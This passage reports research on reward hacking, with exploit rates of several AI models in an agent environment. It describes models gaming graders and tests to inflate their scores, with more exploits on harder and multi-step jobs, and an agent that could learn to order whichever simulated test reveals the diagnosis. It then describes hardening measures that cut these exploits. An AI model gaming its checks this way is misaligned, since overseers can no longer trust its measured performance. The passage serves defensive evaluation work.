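Exploit rates for 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no supervised warm-up. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. All their later training differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it fits the idea that strong pressure to score well teaches models to look for ways to raise their scores.

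Thaman then hardened the environment by protecting the files involved in grading, limiting what the agent can read, checking that each step really happened and varying the intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after. Protecting the grading process was the most effective single measure and cut exploits by 41.5%. Limiting file access cut them by 36.9%. Public benchmarks commonly leave grading files within an agent's reach, so the original environment was a realistic baseline.

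Every model had a higher exploit rate on harder versions of the same jobs, where a successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. For OpenAI's o3, the rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and even the two Claude models with no exploits on the standard jobs had a few. The absence of exploits on easier jobs is therefore weak evidence that a model won't use them on harder ones. Exploits also became much more frequent in jobs with five linked steps, where the agent first had to produce something it couldn't check for itself.

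Thaman tested finished models, so the experiment doesn't show what hardening does during training. Hardening could well have a larger effect then, because the algorithm doesn't reinforce exploits that never earn reward.

Simulated patients need the same precautions. DiagAgent's simulator knows the true diagnosis, so a simulated test result might name the disease when the real test would not. An agent trained on such results could learn to order whichever test reveals the answer, and would then diagnose well in simulation but poorly from real test results. To prevent this, the program can search each simulated result for the diagnosis before the agent sees it, and block any that name the disease unless the real test would have done so.
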